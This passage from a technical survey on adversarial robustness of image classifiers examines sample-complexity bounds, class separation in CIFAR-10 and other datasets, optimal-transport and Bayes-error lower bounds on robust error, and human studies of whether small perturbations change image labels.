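Li and colleagues also proved bounds for data on a k-dimensional surface. The number of parameters needs to grow exponentially only in k, up to logarithmic factors, and some exponential growth in k is unavoidable. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that natural photographs of one class vary in about ten dimensions. At k = 10 and the same separation, the lower bound is less than one parameter, ignoring constants, so it doesn't rule out any model size. The bounds also assume that the attacker stays on the surface, but real attacks on images alter pixels individually and usually leave it.

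### Rates of robust learning

Two papers from 2026 seem at first to contradict Schmidt and colleagues. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that robustness requires no additional data in the worst case. The number of examples depends on the VC dimension v, the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. If some classifier in the family has a robust error of zero, then about

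(v + log(1/δ)) / α

examples are enough for a robust error of at most α with probability 1 − δ, whatever the perturbation sets. Ordinary learning needs the same number, up to a constant factor. The target is the label of the original input x.

The results are compatible because Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound covers every data distribution, while Schmidt and colleagues studied an easy one. For linear classifiers, v grows in proportion to d, and ordinary learning already needs a number of examples proportional to d on the hardest distributions. On Schmidt and colleagues' distribution, ordinary learning needs only one example, so their result reveals the additional examples that robustness requires.

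The bound also requires a learner that can output classifiers from outside the original family. Earlier work found a family with a VC dimension of 1 in which no learner confined to the family can become robust. Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner trains robust classifiers on random subsets of the data and combines their predictions by vote. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) also combines classifiers trained on resampled data. Neither result makes a single adversarially trained network robust, but both suggest that some of the data shortage comes from the training method.

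Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, separated the cost of limited data from the cost of the attack. They also use the label of x as the target. In a simple case, the true probability changes at a bounded rate, and the share of inputs with a probability within t of one half is at most proportional to t. The best achievable robust error then exceeds the Bayes classifier's clean error, in the worst case, by an amount of order

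n^(−2/(d+2)) + ε

The first term is the usual error from learning from n examples. The second remains even if the learner knows the distribution, because the attacker can push inputs near the boundary across it. For some attack sizes, a classifier whose clean error falls at the best possible rate must have robust error that falls more slowly than the best possible rate. In this model the correct label can change within B(x), so limited data alone does not explain this conflict.

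Pang and colleagues give no rate for SCORE's promised convergence to the truth as the data grow. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, come closest to supplying one, though for models that predict a number. Their risk compares the prediction f̂(x′) with the truth f(x) at the original input, but their proof splits it in two:

E max |f̂(x′) − f(x)| ≤ E max |f̂(x′) − f(x′)| + E max |f(x′) − f(x)|

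Each maximum is over x′ in B(x). The first term on the right is the regression version of SCORE, and the second does not depend on the estimator. For functions with bounded slope, Peng and Yang prove that the best worst-case value of the left side is of order ε + n^(−1/(d+2)). Rearranging the inequality gives a bound of the same order for the SCORE term. When ε is smaller than n^(−1/(d+2)), the SCORE term shrinks at the same rate as ordinary regression error. For a fixed ε, the bound levels off at order ε as n grows, so it does not show whether the SCORE term keeps falling.

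At that rate, halving the error takes 2^(d+2) times as much data, or about 4,000 times as much for ten-dimensional inputs. Convergence in the limit is therefore weak evidence of what a network can learn from the available images.

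## Whether labels change at the perturbation sizes used on images

CIFAR-10 pictures meet the label-invariance condition if changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 never changes a picture's correct label. Researchers have studied whether photographs meet this condition by measuring distances between natural images, estimating the density of each class, and asking people to label altered images. The results support different answers, partly because the methods measure different things.

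### Distances between images of different classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) used an exact search on four datasets to find the ℓ∞ distance from each training and test image to the nearest training image with a different label. If every such distance exceeds 2ε, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε cannot turn two differently labeled images into the same picture.

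| Dataset | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The closest two CIFAR-10 images with different labels are about 54/255 apart, more than three times 2ε. The SVHN row leaves out three of the 73,257 training images. Two were copies of one picture, labeled "1" and "5", and the other was very noisy. In Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues left out three pictures that each appeared twice with different labels, along with two noisy images. When two copies of a picture have different labels, no classifier can label both correctly, even without an attacker, but these cases are too rare to matter for accuracy.

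Yang and colleagues also proved that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every perturbation up to r. Like Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's classifier, it gives each input the label of the nearest natural image. An image moved by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. They conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They argue that the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't apply to real images, because the classes in the theorem's data model are not separated.

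To check that a neural network can represent such a classifier, they trained one on the CIFAR-10 test images. It labeled 100% of them correctly without an attack and 99.99% under attack. A network of the same design, given ordinary adversarial training without the test images, correctly labeled 93.5% of attacked training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images. These results suggest that the difficulty is in generalizing to new images rather than in fitting the training images.

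However, a control experiment in the same paper weakens the argument from separation. Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels and measured the distances again. For CIFAR-10, the smallest distances were 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 from test to training images, both still above 0.062. The average distance fell only from 0.479 to 0.476. So even a random labeling of these CIFAR-10 images passes the test, and by the theorem, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for it. Most of the separation must come from any two photographs differing a lot in at least one pixel, whatever they show. In SVHN, by contrast, the smallest training distance fell to 0.012 with random labels, so images that are close together do share the same real label.

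Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem applies to the full distribution, while they measured only finite samples. They argue that any images from different classes that lie close together are too rare to appear in the test sets, so they still expect high accuracy and robustness on those sets.

That expectation fails for the model they argue against. In the version of Tsipras and colleagues' data with 10,000 weak features and ε = 0.06, any two inputs differ by random noise in every weak feature, and the largest of those 10,000 differences is big. In a sample of 60,000 inputs, the closest pair from different classes would typically be more than 4 apart, over 30 times the 2ε = 0.12 needed to pass the separation test. Yet no classifier has a robust accuracy above 95% on the full distribution, and reaching 95% lowers clean accuracy by almost five points. A classifier that memorised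 the sample would look perfect on it but fail on new inputs.

The measurements therefore show that a rule can fit the existing images robustly, but not whether any rule is both accurate and robust on new images.

### Matching images that an attacker can confuse

Optimal transport, the mathematics of pairing up two distributions as cheaply as possible, turns distances into a minimum error rate. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, consider two equally common classes. If a cat and a horse lie within 2ε of each other, the attacker can turn both into the same picture, and any classifier gets at least one of them wrong. With k images of each class, the calculation goes as follows:

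1. Compute the distance from every cat to every horse.
2. Mark the pairs that are at most 2ε apart.
3. Find the largest number M of marked pairs that share no image.

The lowest possible robust error on these images is then M/(2k). If an attacker can pair off 500 of 2,000 cats with 500 of 2,000 horses, every classifier, whatever its type, has a robust error of at least 12.5% on the 4,000 images, and some classifier achieves exactly that.

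Bhagoji and colleagues used 2,000 training images from each of two classes. On CIFAR-10, the minimum error against an ℓ∞ attacker was zero until ε reached about 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. On MNIST, it stayed near zero until ε reached 0.5, which is large enough for an attacker to turn every image into the same uniform gray.

These figures depend on the sample. A conflict that starts at ε = 0.2 implies that the closest pair was about 0.4 apart, whereas Yang and colleagues found a pair only 0.212 apart among all 50,000 training images. Comparing ten classes instead of two accounts for some of the difference, but larger samples also contain closer pairs. The minimum error on a sample is, on average, no higher than the minimum for the full distribution, because the distribution's best classifier can also be used on the sample, where another may do better. A positive minimum would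 therefore have been evidence of a conflict, but a minimum of zero is only weak evidence against one. The minimum would also be zero for the data of Tsipras and colleagues.

With more than two classes, looking only at conflicts between pairs of images is not enough to find the best possible robust accuracy. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...*, give each image v a number q_v, the probability that a possibly randomised classifier labels it correctly whatever the attacker does. When the perturbation sets of several images from different classes share a point, their q_v values can add up to at most 1, because the classifier has to divide its probability among their classes at that point. The best classifier maximises the average q_v subject to these limits, and finding that maximum is a linear program.

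Suppose three equally likely images belong to three different classes, and any two of them can be perturbed into the same picture. If no single picture is within reach of all three, the classifier can split its answer evenly between the two possible classes at each shared picture, and its error is 1/2. If all three can be perturbed into the same picture, the error rises to 2/3.

On the full CIFAR-10 training set, Dai and colleagues found a minimum error of zero for Euclidean attacks of size 1 and 2. Changing every one of an image's 3,072 pixel values by at most 8/255, the usual limit, moves it a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74, so the minimum is zero for those attacks too. The best models with proven robustness had errors of 60% at size 1 and 80% at size 2. At a moderate Euclidean attack size of 3, the researchers counted three million overlaps among three images and ten million among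 four, but none of them raised the computed minimum.

Others have extended these calculations. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) covers losses other than the 0-1 error. Dohmatob's *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives bounds from the geometry of the class distributions, which nobody knows for photographs. Pydi and Jog's *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (2019) reports some non-zero minimum errors for CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, and for versions of these datasets with added data. But Yang and colleagues cite that paper and the one by Bhagoji and colleagues as finding a minimum error of zero at typical attack sizes, so the non-zero values are presumably for larger attacks.

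### A bound from estimated Bayes error

Zhang and Sun (2024) reach a far more pessimistic conclusion in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. They study certified robust accuracy, the share of images that a model labels correctly and for which a proof rules out any successful attack. They calculate that no classifier can exceed 67.49% on CIFAR-10. The best published results they cite rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. The 67.49% bound is for ε = 2/255, so it would be lower at the usual 8/255.

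Their idea is that robust training makes every image lend its label to its neighbors. Near a boundary the borrowed labels contradict each other, and this adds uncertainty that was absent from the original data. They estimate the resulting error in four steps:

1. Estimate the density of each class with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every image and adds up the bumps.
2. Blur each density by averaging it over the perturbation set. Call the result q.
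3. Assign each point to its most probable class under q, and blur these hard labels in the same way. The region N where labels now mix lies along the class boundaries.
4. Count everything in N as an error. Elsewhere, count the probability of all classes except the most probable one.

In symbols,

error = ∫_N q(x) dx + ∫_outside N (1 − max_k q(k|x)) q(x) dx

For CIFAR-10 this comes to 32.51%.

The bound depends heavily on the width of the bumps placed on the training images in the first step. Zhang and Sun prove that the Bayes error is zero unless the same input can occur with two labels. No CIFAR-10 image in Yang and colleagues' measurements occurred with two labels, since the closest pair with different labels was 54/255 apart. Without bumps, each training image is a single point. Blurring by 2/255 spreads it over a tiny cube, and blurring the labels again extends their reach to 4/255. Labels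 from different classes never meet, so the error is zero and the bound is 100%. With very wide bumps, the ten classes become almost indistinguishable and the bound drops to about 10% or below. With 5,000 training images per class in 3,072 dimensions, the data provide little information about the density between images.

Even with exactly known densities, the formula can give a positive error when the true robust error is zero. Suppose inputs of class A are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and those of class B between 2 and 3, the classes are equally common, and ε = 0.4. A classifier that splits the line at 1.5 makes no robust errors, because the attacker can't move a class A input above 1.4 or a class B input below 1.6. But the blurred data of class A extend up to 1.4, and the twice-blurred labels of class B extend down to 1.2. The region N therefore contains some of the blurred data, and the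 formula gives an error of 2.5%. In effect, the formula requires robustness around inputs that the attacker has already altered.

Existing networks also appear to violate the bound. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has an AutoAttack accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, and a model that withstands every change of up to 8/255 also withstands every change of up to 2/255. AutoAttack can miss successful attacks, so this does not strictly refute the bound. But for the bound to hold, more than 6% of all test images would need to have a successful attack within 2/255 that AutoAttack failed to find within a range four times as large, which is hard to believe.

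The estimate of ordinary Bayes error looks too high as well. Zhang and Sun put it at between 3.1% and 5.2% for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, yet the best ordinary classifiers misclassify only 0.5% of CIFAR-10 test images. For these reasons, 67.49% is not a credible limit on what robust classifiers can achieve, and it gives little reason to think labels change at 8/255.

A companion paper relaxes the demand for robustness. In *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024), a classifier may fail on a share κ of the points around an image. For an ℓ∞ attacker and n pixel values, the best such classifier is still fully robust around each image that passes, but only within a distance of

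ε (1 − (2κ)^(1/n))

For CIFAR-10 and κ = 0.1, this is about 0.05% of ε, so the bound rises to about 91%. An existing training method comes within 0.2 points of it. The result applies to random noise, which seldom crosses a boundary in high dimensions, but not to an attacker who searches for the worst point. Zhang and Sun concede that the method requires the true label probabilities, which may be hard to obtain.

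### What people see in altered images

All of these calculations use only the labels of natural images. But an attacker can produce a picture that looks like a different class to people and is still far from any natural image of that class. If human judgment defines the correct label, we can't tell from the distances whether a perturbation changes that label.

In 2018, Mahmood Sharif and co-authors ran online studies with MNIST and CIFAR-10 images altered within limits that earlier papers had used. Participants frequently assigned an original and its altered version to different classes. The researchers concluded that two images separated by a small distance in the usual norms may not look alike to people. Their studies covered several norms, so this finding alone does not show how often the label changes at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

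Tramèr and colleagues tried to alter handwritten digits so that people would see a different digit while a robust model kept its original answer. They succeeded on some digits at ℓ∞ sizes of 0.3 and 0.4. Some of the models were provably robust to changes of that size, so they were guaranteed to keep an answer that people now considered wrong.

The separation test does not detect these label changes. The closest differently labeled MNIST images are 0.737 apart, so the dataset passes the test at ε = 0.3. The classifier in Yang and colleagues' theorem would then have no robust errors on those images, but it would also keep the original label on every altered digit that people read differently. Separation therefore proves that the usual robust error can be zero on the measured images, but not that the perturbations leave the correct labels unchanged, unless one defines the correct label of an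 altered image as that of the nearest natural one.

The ℓ∞ perturbation size of 0.3 used on MNIST is about ten times the 8/255 used on photographs, large enough for an attacker to turn a white pixel distinctly gray and draw a faint new stroke. The MNIST results make it plausible that robust models become too insensitive under strong attacks, but they don't show how common this is on CIFAR-10.

Bartoldson and colleagues came closer to the disputed case with a small human evaluation on CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had altered, at the standard perturbation size, to fool their best model. They estimated that human accuracy on attacked images levels off near 90%, about where their scaling laws predict model accuracy will. They attribute this to attacks that produce invalid images, which no longer fit their original labels.

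If that estimate is right, label invariance fails for some CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, at least when human judgment determines the labels. It is less clear how much this matters for the trade-off. If the labels of about 10% of images can change within ε, Chowdhury and Urner's limit would allow the whole average gap of 7.6 points in clean accuracy.

That limit is only a maximum, and the true loss could be zero. In the example with alternating stripes, an attacker could change the Bayes label of up to half of all inputs before clean and robust accuracy came into conflict. The human estimate of the share of changed labels is also rough. Some CIFAR-10 pictures are hard to recognise even before an attack, which would make the share smaller than 10%. And a person who can no longer tell what a picture shows does not necessarily see another class. But the attacks were designed to fool a network, and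 attacks designed to fool people might change more labels.

The human results put a rough limit on how much of today's robust error comes from invalid images. The leading CIFAR-10 model gets about 26% of images wrong under attack. If people would get about 10% wrong, then roughly 16% are images that the model gets wrong but people could label correctly, and changed labels can't explain those failures.

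### Changed labels and changed probabilities

Pang and colleagues' argument requires only that a perturbation change the probabilities of the labels, not which label is most likely. If a perturbation lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.9 to 0.6, the fixed target is already wrong. Neither distances between images nor the matching calculations can detect this change, because each image in the standard datasets has only one label.

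The labels that different people give the same image could reveal such changes. The CIFAR-10H dataset records how many people chose each class for CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and Sun cite it in reply to the separation results, reporting that people disagreed about more than a third of the images. They argue that some uncertainty is unavoidable because photographing and compressing a scene destroys information. One of their examples is a picture that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog.

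Disagreement of this kind shows that many labels are uncertain, but not that a perturbation changes them. If 98% of people call a picture a cat, and 95% call an altered copy a cat, the hard label is the same. The fixed target is slightly wrong, by a KL divergence of 0.012, compared with 0.226 for the change from 0.9 to 0.6. Labels are most likely to change on pictures where two classes are almost tied, and these could be a small part of the third on which people disagree. Some of the disagreement may also come from careless answers.

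Zhang and Sun's strictest definition of robustness obscures this difference. It requires a classifier to be right about every label that can occur in the perturbation set, so an image with any uncertainty counts as a complete failure. If a third of images have uncertain labels, robust accuracy by that definition can't exceed two-thirds. By the usual definition, an image whose label is "cat" with 98% probability adds only 0.02 to both the expected robust error and the expected clean error, as long as the model answers "cat" throughout B(x). Uncertainty that stays constant within B(x) therefore lowers clean and robust accuracy equally and creates no conflict between them. When Zhang and Sun applied the strict definition to a simple two-dimensional dataset, a network's robust accuracy fell from 84.24% to less than 0.00001% as they drew more test points. They say such reductions may call for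 rethinking the robustness requirement.

CIFAR-10H covers unaltered images, and the human studies of altered images mostly asked which class people saw. Testing the premise behind SCORE requires many people's labels for each picture and for copies of it attacked at 8/255. The share of pictures whose most popular class changed would measure how often label invariance fails, and shifts in the label distributions of the remaining pictures would show how wrong the fixed target is for them.
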